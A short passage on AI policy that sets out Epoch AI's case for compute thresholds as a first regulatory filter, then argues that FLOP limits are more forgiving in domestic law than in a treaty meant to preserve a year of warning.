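Epoch AI still sees a role for compute thresholds as a first filter. Before training starts, developers know roughly how much compute they will use, and auditors can check the figure afterwards. Tests can then measure what the model can do. Rules for whole companies could cover the research and tools that a threshold for individual models misses.

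This defence works better for domestic law than for a treaty. If a domestic threshold catches a harmless model, the developer must run some unnecessary tests, and regulators with other powers can still examine a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. A treaty that relies on a FLOP limit to preserve a year of warning has much less room for error, because a developer with better methods could use up that year with a smaller run that stays within the limit.
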